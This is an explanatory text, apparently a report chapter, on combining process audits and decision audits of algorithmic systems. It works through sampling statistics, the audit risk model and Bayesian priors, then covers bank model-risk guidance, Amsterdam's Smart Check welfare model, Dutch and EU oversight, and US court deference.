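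Suppose the benefits office refuses 12,000 claims a year, 576 of them wrongly. Self-employed people receive 1,600 of the refusals, including 160 of the wrongful ones. Only 5 per cent of those 160 people appeal, perhaps because their takings really are above the limit and the letter looks right. Among the other 416 wrongly refused people, 25 per cent appeal. If the tribunal always decides correctly, 8 self-employed people and 104 others win. Self-employed people would then account for 7 per cent of successful appeals but 28 per cent of wrongful refusals, and the office might conclude from the appeals that its model handles their claims well.

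The success rate is misleading too. Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the chance that a wrongly refused person appeals, and b the chance that a correctly refused person does. The share of appeals that succeed is

ea / [ea + (1 − e)b]

Here e is 0.048 and a is 112/576, or about 0.19. If b is 0.02, about 33 per cent of appeals succeed. A critic who cited that figure as the share of refusals that are wrong would overstate it, because wrongly refused claimants are more likely to appeal than those correctly refused. The office would understate it by citing the 112 of 12,000 refusals overturned on appeal, or 0.9 per cent, because most wrongly refused claimants did not appeal. Neither figure includes mistaken approvals, because people rarely appeal against them.

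Random case review avoids this because the office, not the claimant, chooses the files, and each file's chance of selection is known. A simple random sample of 400 refusals would include only about 53 from self-employed people, so the office might draw 200 from them and 200 from everyone else. Suppose caseworkers who haven't seen the model's output find 20 wrongful refusals in the self-employed sample and 8 in the other. The estimated error rates are 10 and 4 per cent. To estimate the overall rate, the office weights each by that group's share of all refusals:

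(1,600 × 0.10 + 10,400 × 0.04) / 12,000 = 4.8 per cent

With samples of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.4 to 7.2 per cent. Adding the samples together would give 28 out of 400, or 7 per cent, which is too high because self-employed people make up half the sample but only 13 per cent of refusals. The office should sample approvals in the same way to find people it paid by mistake.

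Appeals are still useful for finding kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for, and a tribunal's reasons may explain them better than a reviewer's tick. The office can then search its random sample for the same error to estimate how common it is. A random sample can still produce an unreliable figure, as it did with the Board's 94 per cent. The office needs to define an error before the review starts, and the reviewers should have nothing to gain from a low count.

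## Weighing the two kinds of evidence together

Mökander argues that the next step for AI auditing is to link process audits and technology audits in one structured procedure. Financial auditors already have such a procedure. They test a company's controls and, if the controls work, check fewer of its transactions. An auditor of the benefits office could use the same reasoning to choose how many claims to re-decide, but would first have to quantify how much to trust the office's controls.

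### Controls and transactions in a financial audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, divides audit work into tests of controls and substantive procedures. In a test of controls, the auditor might check whether a manager approved every payment above $10,000. In substantive procedures, the auditor looks for errors in the accounts themselves. These procedures include tests of details, such as comparing a payment with the supplier's invoice, and analytical procedures, such as asking why wages rose by a fifth when staff numbers did not change.

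Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors who want to rely on a control need evidence that it was well designed and worked throughout the period. Asking staff about it isn't enough. Watching them work gives better evidence, inspecting documents is usually better still, and performing the control again is best. Auditors still have to test the control when the transactions look right, because accounts may contain no errors even if nobody was checking them. However well the controls work, auditors must also carry out some substantive procedures on every significant account.

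Direct checks are sometimes not enough either. The PCAOB warns that this can happen when information exists only in electronic form or when an estimate comes from a complex model. Suppose the only record of a claimant's income is a figure in the benefits office's database. A caseworker who re-decides the claim from that figure can't tell whether somebody altered it, so the auditor has to test the controls over who can edit the database.

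One sample can serve both purposes. The auditor could take 150 refusals and check both whether a second reader reviewed each file and whether each refusal was right. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors should use the larger of the two sample sizes they would have chosen for separate tests, and evaluate the two results separately. A refusal may be correct even if no second reader reviewed the file, so auditors normally expect more skipped controls than wrong results.

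### The audit risk model

Auditors relate the two kinds of evidence with a simple formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the terms for financial statements, where a misstatement is "material" if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. For the benefits office, an error rate of 2 per cent or more could count as material.

| Term | In a financial audit | In the benefits office |
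|---|---|---|
| Audit risk (AR) | A material misstatement exists and the auditor misses it | The error rate is 2% or more and the auditor misses it |
| Inherent risk (IR) | A material misstatement could arise, ignoring any controls | The error rate would reach 2% without any controls |
| Control risk (CR) | The company's controls fail to prevent or correct it in time | Testing and second readers fail to bring the rate below 2% |
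| Detection risk (DR) | The auditor's own procedures fail to find it | The sample of re-decided claims contains no errors |

Suppose the office has retrained its model on more self-employed claims, and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent. The auditor cautiously sets inherent risk at 1, so the detection risk that the sample may carry is 0.05 divided by the control risk. The rare-failure formula, with a confidence of 1 − DR and a failure rate of 2 per cent, then gives the number of error-free cases needed:

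| Control risk | Allowable detection risk | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reliance on controls) | 5% | 149 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 114 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 69 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 35 |

The auditor avoids re-deciding 80 claims, or about two weeks' work for one caseworker, by judging control risk to be 0.2. But the sample would not reveal it if that judgement were wrong. If the true figure is 0.5, 69 clean cases leave an audit risk of about 12 per cent. If the controls do nothing, the risk is about 25 per cent, five times what the auditor meant to accept.

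There is no standard way to calculate control risk from a test of controls. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who believes that the controls would catch a serious misstatement about half the time and therefore puts the risk at 50 per cent. At the benefits office, the auditor might learn from planted errors that second readers catch four-fifths of mistakes. That doesn't put control risk at 20 per cent, because the final error rate also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. If the model gets 5 per cent of claims wrong, the readers bring the error rate down to 1 per cent, which is acceptable, but if it gets 15 per cent wrong, they leave 3 per cent, which is too high. The readers also see only refusals, so they can't catch mistaken approvals.

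The PCAOB uses a longer version of the formula that splits detection risk into the risk that analytical procedures miss the problem and the risk that tests of details miss it. The benefits auditor might compare the office's refusal rate with those of similar offices, and judge that this comparison would miss an excessive error rate 30 per cent of the time. With control risk at 0.5, the acceptable risk of the tests of details missing the problem could then be 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3), or one-third, and 55 clean cases would be enough. That is another 59 fewer cases, but the reduction depends on another judgement, the 30 per cent estimate.

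Multiplying the risks also assumes that one check is no more likely to fail when another has failed. Suppose the second readers and the caseworkers who re-decide the sample both wrongly count a business's takings as income. The auditor's sample would then miss the same errors the readers missed, however many claims it contained. The PCAOB offers the model as a planning aid and cautions that it omits some factors that may matter.

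The formula also gives the chance that the error rate is too high and the auditor misses it, but a manager who receives a clean report wants to know how likely it is that the error rate is too high despite the report. If 100 offices each have a control risk of 0.2, twenty have too many errors, and five of those pass the test. If the other 80 make no errors, they pass too, so five of the 85 clean reports are wrong, or about 6 per cent. With control risk at 0.5, the figure is 9 per cent. With control risk at 1, every office has too many errors, so every clean report is wrong. But auditors who set a risk at 1 normally mean that they place no reliance on the controls, not that they are certain of a problem. To work out the probability the manager wants, they need to state how likely they thought it was, before sampling, that the error rate was too high.

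### Conservative Bayesian inference

Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessing safety-critical software. The assessor starts with a prior belief about the software's failure rate, supported by evidence about how it was built. Each failure-free test then raises the assessor's confidence.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is, and few people could defend so detailed an opinion. With the conservative method, the assessor makes only one or two statements, then reports the least favourable result from all the complete sets of beliefs that fit them.

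Suppose the benefits auditor has examined the data, design and testing of the retrained model, and is 80 per cent sure that it gets no more than 0.2 per cent of decisions wrong. The auditor wants to know how sure to be, after n clean cases, that the error rate is no more than 2 per cent. In the least favourable set of beliefs, the 80 per cent sits exactly at an error rate of 0.2 per cent. The other 20 per cent sits just above 2 per cent, because among unacceptable models the one that barely misses the standard is the most likely to produce a clean sample. If θ is the prior confidence, ε is 0.002 and p is 0.02, confidence after n clean cases is at least

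θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For 69 clean cases, this gives

(0.8 × 0.871) / (0.8 × 0.871 + 0.2 × 0.248) ≈ 0.93

If the auditor had assumed instead that a bad model would get 5 per cent of decisions wrong, the answer would have been above 99 per cent. The conservative method doesn't allow that assumption, because the process evidence doesn't show how often a bad model would be wrong.

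The prior still has a large effect on the number of cases needed for 95 per cent confidence:

| Prior confidence that the error rate is at most 0.2% | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 238 |
| 50% | 162 |
| 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 42 |

An auditor who starts at 95 per cent needs no cases. The method is therefore conservative only in how it treats whatever the assessor does not specify, and it does not protect against an overconfident starting figure.

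Its developers know that this figure is hard to justify. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues spend much of *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* on the "difficult problem of expressing prior beliefs". They study software simple enough that it might never fail in its intended setting. A short program that applies the income limit might qualify, but a model trained on caseworkers' files almost certainly would not.

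Nobody seems to have calibrated such priors for AI. Researchers would need to collect the systems that auditors had rated 80 per cent likely to meet the standard, measure their error rates, and check whether about four-fifths met it. Without that work, an auditor's estimate of 80 per cent is a personal opinion, even after months of careful examination. The maturity matrix that Kim and colleagues designed doesn't provide a calibrated prior either.

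This objection seems strong enough to rule out publishing a single Bayesian figure as the result of an AI audit, but the calculation is still useful. The auditor can publish the whole table and let readers choose the row that matches their own view of the process evidence. With 250 clean cases, even a reader who started at 20 per cent should accept the conclusion. If there are only 50, the conclusion depends almost entirely on trust in the process.

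Borrowing a prior from an earlier version of a model can lead auditors to underestimate the risk, even if they are certain that retraining did not make the model worse. Suppose the office believes the old model had an error rate of either 10 per cent or 1 per cent, with equal probability. If it applies those beliefs to the new model, then after 50 clean cases it will put the chance of an unacceptable error rate below 1 per cent. But retraining might have cut a 10 per cent rate to 3 per cent, which is still unacceptable, and left a 1 per cent rate unchanged. The correct figure would then be about 26 per cent, because a model that fails 3 per cent of the time is much more likely to produce 50 clean cases than one that fails 10 per cent of the time, and so is harder to detect.

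Test cases may not be independent, either. Fifty claims from employees of one large company might differ only in name and wage, so the auditor would learn little more from them than from a few. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. Both methods require someone to supply prior beliefs.

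### Tracing faults in both directions

Auditors use what they find in one kind of evidence to decide where to look for faults in the other, which neither formula shows. The PCAOB requires financial auditors who investigate an unusual item to decide whether it indicates an error in the accounts or a weakness in the controls. Under its *AS 2201*, auditors should also use what they find in the accounts to help decide how much to test the controls.

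In the benefits office's bulk audit, the original model wrongly refused 26 of 200 qualifying self-employed people and 6 of 200 qualifying employees. To explain the difference, the auditor would look for what the 26 claims have in common and test each possible cause.

| What the auditor finds | Likely source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The income field contains takings, but the law counts profit | Input data | Enter the profit and run the claim again |
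| Errors are concentrated in kinds of business that are rare in the training files | Coverage of the training data | Add such claims, retrain and measure the errors again |
| The model agrees with past caseworkers, who misapplied the law | Target and labels | Re-decide the old files and retrain on the corrected answers |
| Most of the wrongly refused claims fall just past the threshold | Threshold | Move the threshold and count both kinds of error |

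The auditor should check the inputs first, because correcting them takes little effort and a wrong input can be mistaken for any of the other faults. Suppose the model approves 17 of the 26 wrongly refused claims when the auditor enters profit instead of takings. That leaves 9 wrongful refusals out of 200, or 4.5 per cent, which is too close to the employees' 3 per cent to distinguish in a sample of this size. If five of those nine fall just past the threshold, the auditor would also ask who set it and why.

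The auditor then asks how the fault survived both the person who defined the income field and the person who approved tests with hardly any businesses that had high takings and low profits. Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital study similarly found that patients with the same score were not equally ill, and traced this to a target that measured cost. After the repair, the auditor needs a fresh sample, because the developers designed the repair around the 26 claims and it will naturally work on them.

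Evidence from the process can also help the auditor choose which decisions to examine. In an earlier example, the monitoring log was missing 1,500 paper claims that staff had typed in by hand. Suppose 300 of those decisions, or one in five, are wrong. A sample drawn from the log would include none of them because, as the PCAOB points out, auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. A random sample of 149 from all 40,000 decisions would include about six paper claims, and about a third of the time it would include none of the 300 errors. If the auditor samples 30 paper claims instead, the chance of finding no errors falls to about one in 800.

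This targeted sample provides no evidence about the other 38,500 decisions, so the auditor still needs a random one. Staff may also learn where auditors usually look. The PCAOB tells auditors to keep their choices somewhat unpredictable, for instance by arriving unannounced or testing items they would normally consider too small. At the benefits office, an auditor who always samples self-employed claims could spend one day a year checking pensioners' claims.

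### When the findings conflict

Suppose the process auditor praises the office's testing and supervision, but the sample of re-decided claims contains several errors. These findings may not conflict. The process auditor may have examined version 3.2 of the model in spring, while the sample came from version 3.3 in autumn. One auditor may have applied the office's own policy and the other the law. The caseworkers who re-decided the claims may also have made the mistakes, so a second group should check the disputed files.

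If the errors are real, a good opinion of the process can't cancel them out. The PCAOB requires an auditor who finds unexpected errors to reconsider the original risk assessment and change the remaining work accordingly. Suppose the auditor put control risk at 0.2, sampled 69 claims and found three errors. The error rate could still be 2 per cent or lower, since a model exactly at that rate would produce three or more errors in such a sample about one time in six. But the auditor can no longer justify the low figure for control risk. With control risk back at 1, the auditor would need a total sample of at least 386 claims with no errors beyond the first three, and in fact slightly more, because looking at the results twice gives a bad model two chances to pass.

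Few offices would pass that test after such a start. Tracing the three errors to their source is usually better. If they all come from one misread form, the office can correct every claim that used it, and the auditor learns that the tests before release did not cover that form.

The opposite conflict is easier to overlook. Suppose all 149 re-decided claims are correct, but nobody investigates the dashboard's alarms and anyone in the office can change the refusal threshold. The auditor can report that last year's error rate was probably below 2 per cent, but can't conclude from this that the controls are effective. The result also gives little reassurance about next year, when somebody might change the threshold without anyone noticing.

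Before reporting a weakness of this kind, the auditor should find out whether it matters. Missing signatures might mean that readers skipped the files or only forgot to sign them. The auditor could give some of the unsigned files to a fresh reader and see whether they contain more errors than the signed ones. If they don't, the office needs better records, but the claimants probably weren't harmed.

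If the conflict remains after these checks, the auditor should report both findings and explain which decisions each one applies to. The quality of the office's testing does not justify wrongly refusing a claimant. For a minister deciding whether to extend the model to three more regions, the unattended alarms may matter more than last year's clean sample.

### Bank model-risk guidance

American banks have combined the two kinds of evidence for years, mostly to assess models that estimate things like a borrower's chance of defaulting. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April but kept the earlier guidance's three elements of model validation.

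Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining a model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing, which is a form of process audit. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what happened, as in a decision audit but for many decisions at once. Through ongoing monitoring, they check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The guidance connects these activities. For example, if a design relies heavily on expert judgement, outcomes analysis helps to show whether that judgement was sound.

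Suppose a model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 loans will default within a year, and 300 do. The guidance suggests that the bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. If the borrowers the model rated riskiest still default most often, the bank might just scale the predictions up. If borrowers with good scores default as often as those with bad ones, it probably has to rebuild the model. A review of the design might explain the extra defaults, which comparing the totals can't do, by revealing that the developers used only data from years of low unemployment. The review also helps the bank avoid overreacting. Many borrowers lose their jobs together in a recession, so 100 extra defaults are less surprising than they would be if loans defaulted independently, in which case the total would be about seven standard deviations above the prediction.

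The guidance calls for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. Internal auditors generally audit the process of validation, checking whether the bank does this work rigorously rather than repeating it themselves. When a vendor won't disclose its code or data, the bank is still supposed to learn what it can about the design and check the model's results. Evidence from decisions therefore has to make up for some of the missing evidence about process, though it can't do so for rare failures.

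Supervisors have loosened the regime. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The 2026 revision is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

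The revision excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. Examiners may consider what a system is allowed to do, how much harm a failure would cause, who can intervene, and what evidence shows that the controls keep working. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious damage, but the framework imposes no new requirements on banks.

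State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

The April guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as losses, errors in financial reports and poor management decisions. An applicant's interests can differ from the bank's. Outcomes analysis may also miss wrongly refused applicants, since the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. A public office that adopted this regime would have to add wrongful refusals to the outcomes it measures.

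## Combined audits in government and regulated uses

Amsterdam's welfare department judged fairness mainly by harm to applicants when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers did this screening at the time, and more than half of the investigations found no evidence of wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them uncovering real problems. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which officials, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

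Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The main sources for what happened are the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### How Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check

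The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how each piece of information affects the score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because these can reveal ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register lists three impact assessments.

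Criticism from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, led the city to drop some features, including age, but in March 2022 the committee asked the city to stop the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The city then tried the model on a year of past applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

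| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. When the city checked its caseworkers the same way, it found the opposite bias: they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

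To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training record counted. Among people who had needed investigating, they gave less weight to the records of people with non-Western nationalities and more to the records of people with Western ones. They did the reverse for people who had not needed investigating. This almost closed the nationality gap, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city wasn't measuring, widened.

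### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The project's manager wanted perhaps another year to improve it, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot that November. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

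The gap between women and men could be partly due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. Even a model that treated both alike would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Lighthouse Reports describes the nationality gap as substantial, so chance is less likely to explain it.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than people relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

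Several checks contributed to what is now known about Smart Check:

| Check | Kind of evidence | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of the training records | Process | Subjective labels, and far more problem cases than among ordinary applicants |
| Trial on past applications | Decisions in bulk | Bias against non-Dutch applicants and men |
| Same test of the caseworkers | Decisions in bulk | Bias against Dutch applicants and women |
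| Live pilot | Decisions in bulk | More investigations, little gain in accuracy, and a reversed bias |
| Lighthouse Reports' analysis | Both | More wrongful flags for parents, and a conflict between measures of fairness |

The training records probably explain the extra investigations. More than half of the records came from people the city had labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. Suppose a model flags 70 per cent of the applications that need investigating and 26 per cent of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigating, 350 of its 480 flags are right, or 73 per cent. If only 70 do, 49 of its 291 flags are right, or 17 per cent. An auditor who compared the training records with ordinary applications could have raised this problem before the pilot. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed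 it by raising the score at which the model flagged people.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and nobody found it until the model was used on new applicants. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". Amsterdam's first trial is a partial counterexample, because it revealed a bias without exposing anyone to a needless investigation. A second such trial of the corrected model on newer applications might have revealed the reversal too.

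The city did most of these checks itself, so they weren't independent audits. Lighthouse Reports provided the outside examination, but privacy law prevented it from seeing applicants' records. So it wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, and they sent back only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first, to the organisation's knowledge. Its obvious weakness is that the auditor has to trust the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

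No audit could have settled the Participation Council's objection. Even a model with equal error rates would have scored every applicant to find a small minority, and whether that is acceptable is a political question. Bias also remained in welfare screening after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

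### The Netherlands Court of Audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the national government spends money and carries out policy, had no ready-made framework when it began auditing algorithms, so it developed one in 2021 with help from government organisations. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) describes the current version as covering governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. Ethics includes fairness, human autonomy, preventing harm, and explaining how the system works. Brand and colleagues would prefer a separate heading for bias, and note that the framework doesn't deal with human rights in general.

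The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers algorithms chosen because they were in use, affected many people or businesses, and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. Some were simple, such as one that finds the right address for a traffic fine. Others partly automated decisions about housing benefit or pandemic support for businesses.

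Only three of the nine algorithms examined by the Netherlands Court of Audit met all the basic requirements, according to *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). These were the traffic fine algorithm, one that checks benefit payments, and one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when incidents are likely. Two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

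These are mostly findings about process. A pass for the driving algorithm means that the agency managed it properly, but doesn't show how many fit drivers it turned down. One of the failures shows how the two kinds of evidence depend on each other. The office responsible for identity data used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs, but could not independently verify its judgements. The auditors identified this missing check and warned that it could lead to discrimination, but someone would still have to test the judgements to learn whether the algorithm treated some faces worse than others.

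The court also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Later work by the court suggests that many systems escape this kind of scrutiny. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of them, and had listed only 5 per cent in the national register. They also had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. If auditors choose their targets from those classifications, an organisation can avoid an audit by understating the risk.

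The court audited three more algorithms for its 2025 reports. It chose risk models because of public concern about them. These models select people or businesses for closer checks or help. One of the three belonged to the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, and assessed whether people were to blame for losing their jobs.

The same report, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW* by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Netherlands Court of Audit), criticises how the social affairs minister oversees benefit payments. The UWV and the Social Insurance Bank each have internal auditors who check whether people receive what the law entitles them to. The minister had dropped a three-yearly review of those auditors and relied on quality checks of whether they followed proper procedures, which did not cover how well they found unlawful payments. In 2024 it became public that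 the UWV might have got tens of thousands of disability benefits wrong since 2020. The report does not attribute those possible errors to the dropped review, but it concludes that the minister had too little assurance that payments were lawful.

### Before and after sale under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, most of the examination takes place before anyone uses the system. Brand and colleagues explain that Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use. To prepare, the provider, usually the developer, must set up a quality management system under Article 17. This covers design, testing, data management and who is responsible for what, among other things. The provider must also write technical documentation that shows how the system meets the Act's requirements.

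For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in welfare and hiring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its own documentation, and confirms that the system's design and monitoring plan match that documentation. This is a self-assessment rather than an audit, because nobody independent takes part. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessor called a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised technical standards. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the documentation, and can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. AI in products such as medical devices generally goes through the existing approval procedure for the product.

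After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. These duties produce evidence about decisions, but the provider gathers most of it. The Act doesn't require an independent auditor to re-decide a regular sample of welfare claims, for example. Someone who is refused can ask for an explanation under Article 86, which can help start a case review but doesn't replace one.

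A city that built a system like Smart Check for its own use would be both provider and user. If the system counted as high-risk, the city would assess itself, and a project as well documented as Smart Check might pass. An assessor who took the data requirements seriously could still object to training files so unlike ordinary applications. If the system passed, the city would have to detect a reversed bias through the monitoring it is required to do.

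The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when the duties begin. Until these dates, a public body that wants outside assurance can only arrange it voluntarily or rely on national law and its national auditor.

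### Deference to audit in US courts

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Judges can't realistically examine the inside of each system. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo proposes that judges check whether the agency had its system properly audited and defer to the agency on technical matters if it did.

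The agency would first compile a Model and System Dossier, which would become part of the official record that courts review. The dossier would describe the system's role, including whether staff can overrule it and whether they ever do. It would document where the data came from, how well the system performs for different groups, and how it behaved when testers tried to make it fail. It would also cover monitoring, changes to the system, the explanations available for individual decisions, and the officials responsible. A model used in benefits decisions would need a much fuller dossier than software that sorts mail.

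An agency that kept its dossier up to date, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification would qualify for a safe harbour, in which courts would presume that the technical parts of its action were reasonable. An agency that skipped this work would face more sceptical review. The incentive is sensible, because at present an agency may gain more from writing long justifications for a court than from testing its model.

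A challenger could defeat the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed or a known failure that nobody had fixed. A general claim that AI is untrustworthy would not be enough. If a vendor claimed that the necessary details were trade secrets, the court could let the challenger's experts see them in confidence.

Smart Check shows a weakness in the proposal. In early 2023 the city had impact assessments, bias tests, outside opinions and a monitoring plan. An American court applying the safe harbour then might well have presumed that the system was reasonable, but the pilot showed a few months later that it was not. A court's deference should therefore depend on what the monitoring finds as well as on whether a plan exists.

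### A wrongful refusal by a well-audited system

Suppose the benefits office is an American agency with a complete dossier and an independent auditor's approval. Its model gets 98 per cent of claims right, but it rejects the childminder's claim because it counts her takings as income.

She could challenge the audit. If the agency never tested the model separately on self-employed people, the dossier would show that. She would probably need a lawyer and a statistician to make the argument, and few people who depend on benefits can afford either. An advocacy group might bring the case on behalf of many claimants.

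Her other, simpler argument is that her accounts show she qualifies, whatever the quality of the audit. It isn't clear that the safe harbour would allow this argument. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* limits the presumption to technical matters, but it also says that courts would not try to determine whether the agency's AI-assisted reasoning was correct. An agency's lawyers could use that to argue that a well-audited model's refusal should stand.

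A court should reject that argument because of the error rates. In the earlier example, 576 of the office's 12,000 refusals were wrong, or about one in 21, and among self-employed people the rate was one in ten. A good audit would report these rates accurately, and its report would be evidence that some refusals needed correcting. The presumption should help the agency show that it was entitled to use the model. Whether the childminder's income is below the limit is a separate question, and her accounts are much better evidence on it.

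The two flatmates whose claim was refused because they were treated as a couple would have a harder time challenging the decision. Reasonable caseworkers disagree about their claim, so the flatmates can't point to a clear mistake. Courts often ask only whether an agency's decision was plausible, so the flatmates would probably lose with or without the safe harbour.

If the childminder won, the court would also have to decide what to do about the model. Cancelling every decision it had made would leave thousands of correctly assessed claimants waiting for new decisions. Caputo suggests that courts could often send the matter back to the agency for repair and leave the other decisions in force. The court could order the agency to pay her, correct the income field, and reopen the refused claims of other self-employed people. But if the model had systematically denied benefits to people who qualified,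 the court might have to cancel those decisions.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which supplies hiring software to employers, may show how US courts treat disputed decisions by a vendor's system. Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the federal court in California accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court found no support for treating Workday as an employment agency.

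In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard. The number of people involved could be enormous, since Workday's own filings show that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the period (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). People had until 7 March 2026 to join.

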